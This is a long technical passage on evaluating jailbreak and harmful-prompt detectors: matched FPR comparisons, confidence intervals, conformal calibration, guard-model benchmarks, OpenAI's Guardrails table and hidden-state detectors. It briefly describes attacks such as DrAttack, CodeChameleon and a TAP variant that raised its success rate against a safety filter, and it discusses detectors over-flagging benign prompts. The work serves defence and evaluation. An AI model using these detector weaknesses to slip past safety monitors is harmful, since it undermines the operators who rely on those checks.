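The judge might have helped more if the cascade had sent it different requests. At a threshold of 0.2, the first stage misses about 90 attacks that score below 0.2, and the cascade never sends these to the judge. It also doesn't send the 20 benign requests that score between 0.2 and 0.3, which make up most of the cascade's false alarms. With a band on both sides of the threshold, the judge could have corrected both kinds of error. The judge's existing decisions might also look better with a threshold of 0.3 throughout. The cascade would then flag about 1,756 harmful requests and 11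 benign ones, for a recall of 87.8% at an FPR of 5.2%. Whether that beats the first stage depends on the first stage's recall at the same FPR, which the paper doesn't give.

The paper also tests the same first stage with two other judge models: Qwen3.5-4B, the open model from which CTO was trained, and alias3-max, an 800-billion-parameter model from the same company. The interpolation works for both of these too.

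| | FPR | Recall | First stage at the same FPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, CTO as judge | 14.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% | −0.1 |
| Cascade, Qwen3.5-4B as judge | 14.8% | 91.3% | 94.5% | −3.2 |
| Cascade, alias3-max as judge | 14.3% | 90.0% | 94.2% | −4.2 |
| CTO judge alone | 14.3% | 96.6% | 94.2% | +2.4 |

The larger judge made the cascade worse, but the test used one prompt and one set of labels, so the result is weak evidence about large models in general.

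### The judge alone

The CTO judge does better when it reads every request. It catches 21 more attacks than the first stage does at a threshold of 0.2 and flags four fewer benign requests, so its gain over the first stage doesn't depend on interpolation. Mayoral-Vilches first measured the judge on a subset of 300 harmful requests and all 210 benign ones, where its recall was 96.7%. The later run on the full set gave 96.6%, so the gain doesn't depend on the subset either.

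The number of false alarms the judge prevents at equal recall is harder to estimate. To catch 96.6% of attacks, the first stage would need a threshold below 0.2, and its FPR would be at least 16.2%. Keeping the threshold at 0.2 and flagging a random share of the remaining prompts would reach the same recall at an FPR of 36%. The first stage's actual FPR at that recall is somewhere between the two, and narrowing the range would require results at more thresholds below 0.2.

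The operator could instead choose at random which requests to send to the judge. *FROC* (2024) extends random switching from two detectors to three. Suppose the operator sends a random 34% of requests to the judge and handles the rest with the first stage, mixing its two thresholds so that the overall FPR is 14.8%. The expected recall is 95.3%, which is 0.9 points higher than the cascade's at the same FPR and with the same share of requests sent to the judge. Choosing requests by score was therefore slightly worse than choosing them at random.

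The best detector for an operator depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the base rate of attacks. Provost and Fawcett show in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that a detector can be optimal for some combination of the two only if its operating point lies on the upper edge of the convex hull, the line a string would follow if stretched over all the points on the ROC plot. Of the four points in the first table, only the first stage at 0.3 and the judge alone are on that edge. Moving from the first stage at 0.3 to the judge raises recall and the FPR by almost the same amount, about 7.6 points each. If one request in a thousand is an attack and the benign requests resemble the 210 in this test, the move is worthwhile only when a missed attack is at least about a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm.

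### What 210 benign requests can resolve

All of these FPRs come from only 210 requests. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts than the usual plus-or-minus formula. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

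The detector flagged 31 of 210 benign requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the FPR of 10.6% to 20.2%. Recall was measured on 2,000 requests and is accurate to within about one point. Measuring an FPR near 15% that accurately would take about 4,800 benign requests.

If the judge had cleared four benign requests instead of three, the cascade would have come out 0.2 points ahead of the first stage, and chance alone could easily make that difference. When Mayoral-Vilches reran the detectors on the same 210 benign requests, the first stage at 0.3 flagged 13 instead of 14, and the cascade flagged 32 instead of 31.

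Three clearances in 210 are compatible with a true rate between 0.5% and 4.1%. If the other figures are treated as exact, the cascade's recall is between about 0.8 points below and 1.7 points above the first stage's at the same FPR. The judge may give a small benefit, but one near 5.5 points is very unlikely.

A count of zero only sets an upper limit, as it did for missed attacks in a random review. If a detector flags none of $n$ benign items, the highest FPR $p$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is, for all but very small $n$,

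$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Another CTO test covered instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. At a threshold of 0.5, the first stage flagged none of the 70 harmless texts and caught only 21 of 165 attacks. By this rule, the true FPR on texts like these could still be as high as 4%. Showing an FPR below 1% requires about 300 benign items with no flags, and showing one below 0.1% requires about 3,000. One false positive raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

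### How to run a matched comparison

Both detectors should score the same items, with the same labels. Mayoral-Vilches did this for the subset of 510 requests by rerunning the first stage, the judge and the cascade on those requests instead of copying rates from the full set. If one detector's paper leaves out failed attempts and the other's counts them as negatives, as in the studies by Silverstein and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, no choice of threshold can make their published figures comparable.

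The evaluator then uses separate benign data to set each detector's threshold at the same target FPR, before looking at the test results. Choosing a threshold on the test items makes the FPR look more precise than it is, because the threshold partly fits the quirks of those items. Even with separate data, the two detectors will rarely have exactly the same FPR on the test set. If one has an FPR of 4.6% and the other 5.5%, for example, the evaluator can correct for the difference by interpolating along their curves.

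The main result is recall at a fixed FPR, or FPR at a fixed recall. Provost and Fawcett use the term "Neyman-Pearson criterion" for choosing the detector with the highest recall under an FPR limit. Because detectors' ROC curves can cross, the evaluator should also publish the whole curve, or at least several points in the range where operators might run the detector.

The difference between the detectors also needs a confidence interval, which the evaluator can get with a paired bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement. It is best to draw attacks and benign items separately, to keep their numbers fixed. On each new set, the evaluator calculates the recall of both detectors at the chosen FPR and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the items come in groups,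 such as several attacks with the same goal, the evaluator should draw whole groups, because related items carry less information than independent ones.

Mayoral-Vilches uses 2,000 repetitions and gives paired intervals for several other tasks, but not for WildJailbreak. In a test on 1,000 emails, half of them phishing, the first stage caught 463 of 500 phishing emails and flagged 38 legitimate ones. The cascade also caught 463 but flagged only 34 legitimate ones. Recall is the same, so the comparison is already matched, and the cascade has the lower FPR, 6.8% against 7.6%. Separate intervals for those two rates overlap almost completely. But the cascade sent only eight emails to the judge, and the two detectors gave the same answer on the other 992. The paired interval accounts for this and puts the gain in balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of legitimate emails not flagged)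 between 0.10 and 0.84 points, so the improvement is small but probably real.

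## Five guard models at their default thresholds

Many studies skip the extra work of a matched comparison. They run each detector at its developer's recommended threshold, or at 0.5, and rank the detectors by the results. But developers choose thresholds on different data and with different priorities, so the ranked detectors can have very different operating points.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Punjabi compared IBM's Granite Guardian, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, OpenAI's Moderation service, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 4. Punjabi ran them on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from two public collections, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Their recall on JailbreakBench ranged from 36% to 100%.

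These FPRs differ too much to rank the detectors by recall. A detector that flags 92% of benign prompts would flag about 92% of attacks even if its scores were random.

### Calibration by paraphrase rank

Punjabi's remedy, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration (PCC), replaces the detector's single threshold with a separate one for each prompt. PCC builds on a rank test, whose standard form works as follows.

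1. Write $K$ paraphrases of the incoming prompt.
2. Score the prompt and all the paraphrases with the detector.
3. Count the paraphrases that score at least as high as the prompt, and convert the count into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_j \ge s_0\}}{K+1}$$

4. Flag the prompt if $p$ is no larger than the target FPR, $\alpha$.

Here $s_0$ is the prompt's score and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the scores of its paraphrases. With nine paraphrases and a 10% target, the test flags a prompt only if it scores higher than all nine. If a benign prompt is interchangeable with its paraphrases, it is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, so it ranks first one time in ten and the FPR is 10%, or lower if there are ties.

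This guarantee holds even for small samples and without knowledge of how the detector works, as long as the scores are exchangeable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) defines exchangeability for a similar test: the joint distribution of the scores stays the same under any reordering. The scores don't have to be independent or follow a particular distribution.

The p-values also come in steps of $1/(K+1)$. In an example from *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), a nominal limit of 2.5% is in practice 2%. With nine paraphrases, the smallest possible p-value is 10%, so a test with a 5% target would never flag anything. A 1% target takes at least 99 paraphrases, which means running the detector at least 100 times for every incoming prompt. Punjabi also offers a split-conformal variant that needs less compute. Split-conformal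 methods generally set one threshold in advance from a separate calibration set, much like the quantile rule for a fixed FPR.

PCC brought the FPR on benign content to between 11% and 23%, depending on the detector and the source of the prompts. Recall on JailbreakBench fell to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and to between 10% and 14% for the other four detectors, a range Punjabi describes as near the "structural floor".

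A recall of 10% to 14% at an FPR of at least 11% is roughly what random flagging would produce. Calibration probably made at least one detector worse. The detector with the lowest default FPR started at 5%, which is below every calibrated figure, so its FPR rose. Unless that detector was Llama Guard 4, its recall also fell, from at least 36% to at most 14%.

The likely reason is that a per-prompt threshold ignores how high the scores are. If the test compares an attack with paraphrases of the same attack, all of them are about equally harmful, and a detector that recognises the harm in any wording will score them all high. The original attack is then no more likely than its paraphrases to score highest, so the test flags it about as often as it flags a benign prompt. If so, the low recall of four detectors is a property of the test, and Llama Guard 4 kept more recall because its scores drop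 when someone rewords an attack. PCC may well be a diagnostic for whether a detector has learned to ignore wording, as Punjabi proposes, but the detectors with low recall would be the ones that had learned it. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) points out that evaluations rarely check whether a detector contradicts itself on close paraphrases, so this should be tested directly.

The exchangeability assumption also seems to fail on these prompts. If it held, the p-values would be spread evenly over their possible values, apart from the effect of ties. Punjabi found them clearly uneven for all five detectors, with the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions ranging from 0.13 to 0.28. Ties could explain some of this unevenness, but they lower the FPR, so they can't explain why it is 23%, well above the target of about 10% that the structural floor suggests. The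 choice of prompts is a more plausible cause. The originals were chosen because they contain alarming words, and a paraphrase may lose the alarming word ("kill a process" becomes "stop a program"), so the original gets the top score more often than it would by chance.

The audit is therefore good evidence against rankings made at default thresholds, but it doesn't provide a better ranking, which would require a matched comparison.

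### Benign prompts built to look harmful

XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard are designed to provoke false alarms. XSTest consists largely of safe questions that contain dangerous-sounding words, and OR-Bench-Hard collects harmless prompts that strong models tend to refuse. A detector's FPR on these prompts will be much higher than on ordinary traffic, because both datasets select for the features that detectors respond to.

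The model with normal scores from the first section illustrates the size of the effect. Ordinary benign items have a mean score of 0 and attacks a mean of 2. Suppose that benign prompts built to look harmful have a mean of 1.5. The threshold that flags 1% of ordinary benign items, 2.33, then flags 20% of these lookalikes. Flagging only 1% of the lookalikes would require a threshold of 3.83, which would reduce recall from 37% to 3%.

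How much the lookalikes matter overall depends on how common they are. If they make up a share $w$ of benign traffic,

$$\text{FPR} = (1-w)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,\text{FPR}_{\text{lookalike}}$$

With $w$ at 1%, the detector in the example has an overall FPR of 1.2%. Even if a detector flagged 92% of lookalikes, those flags would add only 0.9 percentage points to its overall FPR. An operator needs the FPR on ordinary traffic to estimate how many users will get a refusal or how many reviewers to hire.

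But that figure shows little about who gets the refusals. Lookalike prompts often come from the same people every day, such as nurses, historians and security engineers, who may find the service close to unusable even when the overall FPR is excellent. Testing on easy benign prompts can hide this problem completely. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* introduced BELLS, a benchmark for detectors from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, and one commenter objected that its benign prompts were too harmless to reveal whether a detector was overcautious. A report therefore needs to give the FPR on lookalike prompts separately from the overall FPR.

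Lookalike prompts have a weakness too, because people disagree about their labels. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) list some of the prompts they count as false positives. One asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved in recent decades, which seems a fair example. But many operators would want a detector to flag two of the others, a request for instructions for remotely accessing an ATM and a request for a Twitter thread on the most common methods of suicide.

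### Six detectors against ten published attacks

Xin and colleagues tested whether published jailbreaks still work against a complete system, in which a detector checks the user's prompt and, where possible, the model's reply. They merged five public benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. Each prompt has a benign counterpart on the same topic. They ran ten attacks against five open models and two from OpenAI, though not every attack on every model.

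The six detectors work in different ways. OpenAI's Moderation service and Llama Guard sort text into categories of harm. Prompt Guard and InjecGuard are small models trained to spot prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input. GradSafe looks at how training a Llama 2 model to comply with the prompt would change its parameters. o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, is asked whether the text describes harmful behaviour.

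On the original prompts, before anyone applied a jailbreak, the results were as follows.

| Detector | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.95 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.60 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0.93 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 0.93 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

The first three happen to have nearly the same FPR, so their recall can be compared almost directly, and Llama Guard's is clearly the highest. We can't tell from the table whether o3 or GradSafe separates harmful prompts from benign ones better than Llama Guard does, because they have slightly higher recall but about twice the FPR.

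Even these differences in FPR are uncertain. A set of heatmaps in the same paper implies an FPR of about 10% for Llama Guard and 2% for GradSafe, which reverses their order in the table. The table's figures are consistent with each other, but the paper doesn't explain why the heatmaps differ from them.

Recall on actual jailbreaks was lower for some detectors. When the target was Mistral 7B, Llama Guard flagged every prompt from the Adaptive attack and 58% from DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts. It flagged 43% from CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a programming task. OpenAI's detector flagged 3% of the CodeChameleon prompts, and o3 flagged 99%. These figures count every attempt as an attack, so they don't depend on automated judges, which produce nearly all published attack success rates according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026).

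Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one of the detectors can catch nearly every attack they tested, and that "when the recall is already high, the focus should shift to lowering false positives". The first claim is weaker than it sounds because Prompt Guard also flagged all the benign prompts, and a detector that does this will catch almost any attack. Without Prompt Guard, the claim depends mainly on o3, which had a false positive rate of 14% and took about seven seconds per item, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard.

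The second claim fits o3, GradSafe and Prompt Guard, which have high recall and too many false alarms. It doesn't fit InjecGuard, which misses more than half of the plain harmful prompts. High recall on published attacks also may not last. Xin and colleagues modified TAP, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting the request, to continue until the reply also got past OpenAI's detector. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no detector. The detector and its threshold were the same in both runs, so its FPR hadn't changed. False positives are probably the bigger problem for an operator facing unsophisticated attackers, but not for one facing attackers who adapt.

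### The dispute over default thresholds

The main argument for testing at default thresholds is that most users keep them. A company that installs a detector may have no labelled data and no one to calibrate it, so it uses the default. Defaults also help prevent biased comparisons. A team that picks each threshold after seeing the test results can make its own detector look better than it will be in use, and it can't do this if someone else has fixed the threshold.

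The argument against comparing detectors at their default thresholds is that the defaults reflect developers' priorities as well as the quality of the detectors. In BELLS, most of the specialised detectors performed poorly, and general models did better when asked only whether a prompt was harmful. The benchmark's FAQ acknowledges that developers probably made their detectors less sensitive because false alarms were worse for them than missed attacks, and calls this "part of the problem". That may be so, but low sensitivity is different from being unable to recognise harm, and an operator can partly fix it by lowering the threshold. General models may still rank higher after correcting for this. A commenter on BELLS reports that in a separate study, general models with a few examples in the prompt beat specialised detectors of similar size even after an adjustment for FPR.

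Prompt Guard has no real default threshold. It outputs separate probabilities for "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak", and the user has to turn them into a decision. Xin and colleagues added the last two and set the threshold at 0.99, and the detector flagged every plain prompt, harmful or benign. In BELLS, however, it flagged none of the plain harmful prompts in some categories, including malware. The most likely explanation is that BELLS used only the "jailbreak" probability, though the two studies may also have tested different versions.

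A test at default thresholds shows how a detector performs if someone installs it and changes nothing, while a matched comparison shows which detector better separates attacks from benign traffic, and so which one to choose if the operator can set the threshold. Claims that a new method improves on an old one need a matched comparison. Setting the thresholds on separate benign data avoids tuning on the test data. 0DIN avoids thresholds by comparing SusFactor with other detectors on AUROC (0.954 on JailbreakBench and 0.878 on WildGuardTest), but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at a low FPR.

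### How averages hide the operating point

The BELLS leaderboard ranks detectors by a single score. Recall on jailbreaks and recall on plain harmful prompts count for 25% each, and the false-positive rate (FPR) on plain benign prompts counts for the other 50%. If the last part is one minus the FPR, a detector that flags nothing and one that flags everything both score 0.5. A detector with 60% recall and no false alarms scores 0.8, the same as one with 90% recall and an FPR of 30%, which is too high for a public chatbot. The score also leaves out harmless requests inside a jailbreak template, such as a request for a hot chocolate recipe, although some detectors flagged all of these in the BELLS evaluation.

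Averaging the FPR over several benign datasets has a similar effect. Suppose one detector flags 1% of ordinary prompts and 39% of lookalikes, and another flags 15% and 25%. Both have an average FPR of 20%. If lookalikes are 1% of benign traffic, the first detector flags 1.4% of it and the second flags 15%.

F1 is harder to see through because it depends on the mix of attacks and benign items as well. In the results from Xin and colleagues, Prompt Guard has a higher F1 than InjecGuard, 0.67 against 0.60, although it flags everything. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts,

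$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{recall}}{1 + \text{recall} + \text{FPR}}$$

so a detector with no false alarms has to catch more than half of the attacks before it overtakes one that flags every prompt. When a share $\pi$ of the test set is attacks, flagging everything gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. On the WildJailbreak evaluation split, where 2,000 of 2,210 requests are harmful, that comes to 0.95. Averaged with the 0.67 from a balanced set, it makes 0.81, a respectable-looking figure for a detector that would refuse every user.

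## OpenAI's Guardrails benchmark: balanced test data and a recall of zero

The mix of attacks and benign items in a test set distorts precision even more than it distorts F1. Readers can calculate by how much from a table OpenAI publishes for Guardrails, its library for adding safety checks to applications. The library's jailbreak detector sends up to the last ten turns of a conversation to a general language model, which returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the model and the confidence threshold. The example configuration uses the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, and a threshold of 0.7.

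OpenAI's documentation page *Jailbreak Detection* compares four models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. Copies of the page from December 2025 and March 2026 have the same figures.

| Model | AUROC | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
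| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.000 |

The default model scores well on AUROC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign item. At 90% recall, about 97% of the items it flags are attacks. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it catches no attacks.

The page doesn't list FPRs, but they follow from precision and recall when the test set is balanced. With equal numbers of attacks and benign items, true and false positives are in the same ratio as recall and FPR, so

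$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall} + \text{FPR}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{FPR} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the default model at 90% recall, the false positive rate is 0.90 × 0.032 / 0.968, or about 3%. That is about 60 of the 2,000 benign conversations, while a 1% limit allows 20. Normally an operator would raise the threshold until only 20 false positives were left and accept lower recall, but here recall drops to zero.

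### Tied scores

The likely reason is that a language model asked for a confidence score gives only a few distinct values, such as 0.9 or 0.95, so large groups of conversations have exactly the same score. A threshold can't split such a group. OpenAI doesn't publish the individual scores, so this is an inference, but an invented example with only two distinct scores reproduces nearly the whole row for gpt-4.1-mini.

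| Confidence | Attacks | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,800 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1,940 |

A threshold between the two scores flags 1,860 conversations, for a recall of 90%, an FPR of 3% and a precision of 0.968. No threshold gives a recall of exactly 80%, so the precision at 80% recall is also 0.968. The published precision is the same at 80% and 90% recall for all four models, which is a sign of coarse scores. Only a threshold above 0.9 keeps the FPR at or below 1%, but it flags nothing, so recall is zero. The AUROC in this example is 0.935, close to the published 0.928.

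The example also explains the precision of 0.500 at 95% recall. To catch 1,900 attacks, the operator has to flag some of the 200 with the lowest score, which 1,940 benign conversations share. The threshold therefore has to drop to the bottom of the scale, where the detector flags every conversation, half of which are attacks. The FPR formula gives nearly the same result without assuming tied scores. At a precision of 0.5, FPR equals recall, so gpt-4.1-mini must flag at least 95% of benign conversations to catch 95% of attacks.

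The scores from gpt-5 may be just as coarse. Its precision of 0.993 and recall of 0.997 imply an FPR of about 0.7%, or 14 of the 2,000 benign conversations. If it had flagged 21, it would have exceeded the limit, and the last column might have shown a recall near zero instead of 0.997. The 95% confidence interval for 14 in 2,000 runs from 0.4% to 1.2%, so a new sample could easily put it over the limit. When scores are tied, a few more false positives can reduce recall at a fixed FPR from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The result for gpt-4.1 is safer because it flagged only about two benign conversations.

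An operator could also get better than zero recall from the default model by flagging a random third of the conversations that pass the middle threshold. This would lower the FPR to 1% and give 30% recall, using the same random switching that gave the interpolated figures for CTO. A finer score, such as the average of several answers to the same question, would be more useful, but only if it ranked attacks above benign conversations within the tied group.

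OpenAI advises developers to start at a threshold of 0.7 and raise it to between 0.8 and 0.9 if the detector flags too many harmless prompts. It says smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier. On this test set, gpt-4.1-mini catches no attacks at any threshold that brings its FPR down to 1%. The page doesn't give recall or FPR at 0.7, so developers who keep that setting don't know how well the detector performs there.

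OpenAI deserves credit for including recall at a fixed FPR. Without that column, the default model's row would show an AUROC above 0.9, two precision figures near 97%, and one odd value at 95% recall that many readers would overlook.

### What the confidence refers to

Ties can't fully explain the result for gpt-5-mini. Its precision is 0.832 at all three recall levels, so there is probably a threshold with a recall of at least 95% and an FPR of 19% to 20%. If all the conversations above that threshold had the same score, the AUROC would be between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on how the rest ranked. The published AUROC is only 0.813, so the benign conversations above the threshold must tend to score higher than the attacks above it.

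A possible cause is the way the library draws ROC curves, which changed in *Dev/steven/jb eval*, the same code change that introduced the current table. The old plotting code scored each conversation 1 or 0 according to the model's verdict. The new code uses the confidence score in the model's output, whatever the verdict. This works if the score measures how likely the conversation is to be a jailbreak. If a model's score instead measures confidence in its verdict, an obviously harmless conversation gets the verdict "not a jailbreak" with a confidence of 0.99, and the plotting code ranks it among the conversations most likely to be jailbreaks.

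The documentation is consistent with both readings, since it describes the field as a confidence score "for the detection". The library defines the score more explicitly for other checks. According to *Parameterize LLM returning reasoning*, a later code change, the hallucination check prompts the model for "your confidence that the input is hallucinated", and the documentation for the prompt-injection check defines the score as confidence that an action is misaligned. On the benchmark for the prompt-injection check, described on OpenAI's *prompt injection detection* page, gpt-5-mini reaches a recall of 0.998 at 1% FPR. This shows that gpt-5-mini can produce usable confidence scores on some tasks, but the contrast doesn't settle the matter because that benchmark uses different data (1,000 synthetic records of AI agents at work, half of them misaligned).

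Anyone with the individual results could check this in a few minutes by replacing the confidence $c$ with $1 - c$ wherever the verdict was "not a jailbreak" and recomputing recall at 1% FPR. If recall rose well above zero, the problem would be in how the benchmark uses the scores, and the smaller models would be better detectors than they appear in the table.

### Precision at one attack in a thousand

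Half of the conversations in the benchmark are attacks. The share in a real application is usually unknown, but for most services it is surely far lower. If it is one in a thousand, and recall and FPR stay the same, a million conversations include 1,000 attacks, and the default model catches 900 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 999,000, or about 30,000 benign conversations. About 3% of its flags are correct, compared with 97% on the test set.

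The published precision is enough to estimate how often a flag would be correct when attacks are rarer. On balanced data, a precision of 0.968 means the odds that a flag is correct are about 30 to 1. With 999 benign conversations for every attack, false alarms are 999 times as common relative to correct flags, so the odds fall to about 30 to 999.

| Model | Recall | FPR | Precision, half attacks | Precision, one attack in 1,000 |
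|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| gpt-5 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 12% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 90% | 3.0% | 96.8% | 2.9% |
| gpt-5-mini | 95% | 19% | 83.2% | 0.5% |

On balanced data, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 have almost the same precision, 99.9% and 99.3%. If only one conversation in a thousand contained an attack, 50% of the conversations flagged by gpt-4.1 would contain one, compared with one in eight of those flagged by gpt-5. The 50% is very uncertain because it depends on about two false alarms in 2,000. Sampling error alone allows anything from 22% to 78%.

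F1 and accuracy also depend on the mix, but they move in opposite directions. For the default model at 90% recall, F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.06, while accuracy rises from 93.5% to 97.0% because nearly all conversations are now benign and the detector gets 97% of those right. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9%. Recall and FPR stay at 90% and 3%, since each is a share within one class and only the mix has changed.

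The base-rate argument came to jailbreak detection from intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in records of computer activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits how well such a system can perform. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's recall and ignore how rare intrusions are. Axelsson measured a system's usefulness by its "Bayesian detection rate", the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, which is the same as precision. In a journal version a year later, Axelsson added that a substantial Bayesian detection rate may require a false-alarm rate too low to attain in some cases.

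If one conversation in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt, a detector with 90% recall needs an FPR of 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. The Guardrails benchmark, with 2,000 benign conversations, is too small to confirm a rate that low. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true FPR as high as 0.15%.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem and notes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms defeats the purpose of the system. It proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative. A simple version for jailbreaks would act only when the same user is flagged a second time. Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker and every conversation from that user is an attack. If the detector's errors were independent, a second flag would multiply the odds by 30 again,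 and precision would rise from 3% to about 48%. The errors are not independent for the toxicologist whose questions keep setting off the detector, so the second flag adds little evidence.

### Where the conversations came from

The 3% FPR comes from benign conversations that are probably easier to classify than real ones. OpenAI took prompts labeled neither harmful nor adversarial in WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and had gpt-4.1 expand each into a five-turn dialogue. This excludes benign prompts that look like attacks, which cause many false alarms in practice. The best detector in the table, gpt-4.1, also classified benign conversations it had generated. It is unclear whether this helped its results, but a test on conversations from real users would avoid the overlap.

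The attacks also come mostly from one collection. OpenAI drew them at random from a pool of 18,673, of which 14,000 came from Red Queen, 4,136 from a set by Tom Gibbs and 537 from Scale AI's MHJ. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 1,500, 440 and 60 attacks from each, respectively. A detector could miss every MHJ attack and still have 97% recall, so overall recall mostly measures how well a detector recognises Red Queen attacks.

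An earlier version of the table shows how much the choice of data matters. It used single prompts from the JailbreakV-28k dataset as attacks. Half of the negatives were harmless synthetic prompts, and the other half were toxic texts without a jailbreak, which this detector is supposed to leave to other checks. All four models had an AUROC between 0.979 and 0.982, and their recall at 1% FPR ranged from 65% to 74%. With the new data, gpt-4.1's recall rose from 66% to 100%, while gpt-4.1-mini's fell from 65% to zero. OpenAI replaced both the attacks and the negatives, so the two tables don't show which change was responsible.

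The detector's default behaviour has also changed since OpenAI first published the current table, when the model had to give a reason with each verdict. A later code change made the reason optional and turned it off by default, which cut the median response time by 40% on average. OpenAI did not update the table. It says detection performance stays the same without the reason, but gives no recall or FPR for the shorter output.

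A developer can measure both with the library's benchmark software, OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, which runs the detector on any labelled set of conversations and draws the ROC curve. By default, it passes each whole conversation to the detector once. An optional mode evaluates the conversation turn by turn, which is closer to a live chat and gives a benign conversation several chances to trigger a false alarm.

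## Four detectors that read a model's internal signals: thresholds that do not carry over

OpenAI had a language model write its benign conversations, so real users may set off more false alarms than the benchmark suggests. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how large the difference in false alarms can be for detectors that read the target model's internal signals. They set thresholds using tidy, purpose-written instructions and applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. They then reset the thresholds using real prompts and measured how many attacks the detectors still caught.

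Four detectors that read a model's internal signals were tested on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). The tests used the twelve attack families that come with the code for MTK, one of the four detectors.

### What the detectors measure

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious. At each layer, MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records how far down the list the nearest benign ones are. For the $k$ nearest benign prompts (ten by default), the value at layer $\ell$ is

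$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious reference prompts that rank ahead of the $j$-th nearest benign one. If there are none, the value is 5.5. A standard anomaly-detection method, fitted only to benign prompts, then scores how unusual the sequence of values is across all layers.

The other three are simpler. GradSafe, which Xin and colleagues also tested, pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes how training on that pair would change the model's parameters. It then compares those changes with the ones that known unsafe prompts would cause. HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states align with refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The linear probe is a logistic regression on a single layer's hidden state, trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

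Tehabsim and colleagues used windowed perplexity as a baseline, which measures how improbable stretches of the text are under a language model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), this method caught every attack prompt generated by an optimisation program that was not set up to evade it.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed threshold of 0.25 on both of its test sets. Its precision and recall on XSTest imply that this threshold flagged 32 of 250 safe prompts, an FPR of 13%. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) left the threshold to the user and compared detectors by AUROC.

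Zhang and colleagues calibrated their threshold on 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions for training chatbots, setting it so that 5% of the prompts scored higher. On Llama 2, they report 95% recall against GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request.

They also report an FPR of only 2% on lookalike prompts from OR-Bench. That figure probably understates MTK's false positive rate, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the OR-Bench prompts that the target model itself refused, and 200 of MTK's benign reference prompts also come from OR-Bench.

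### From curated instructions to real prompts

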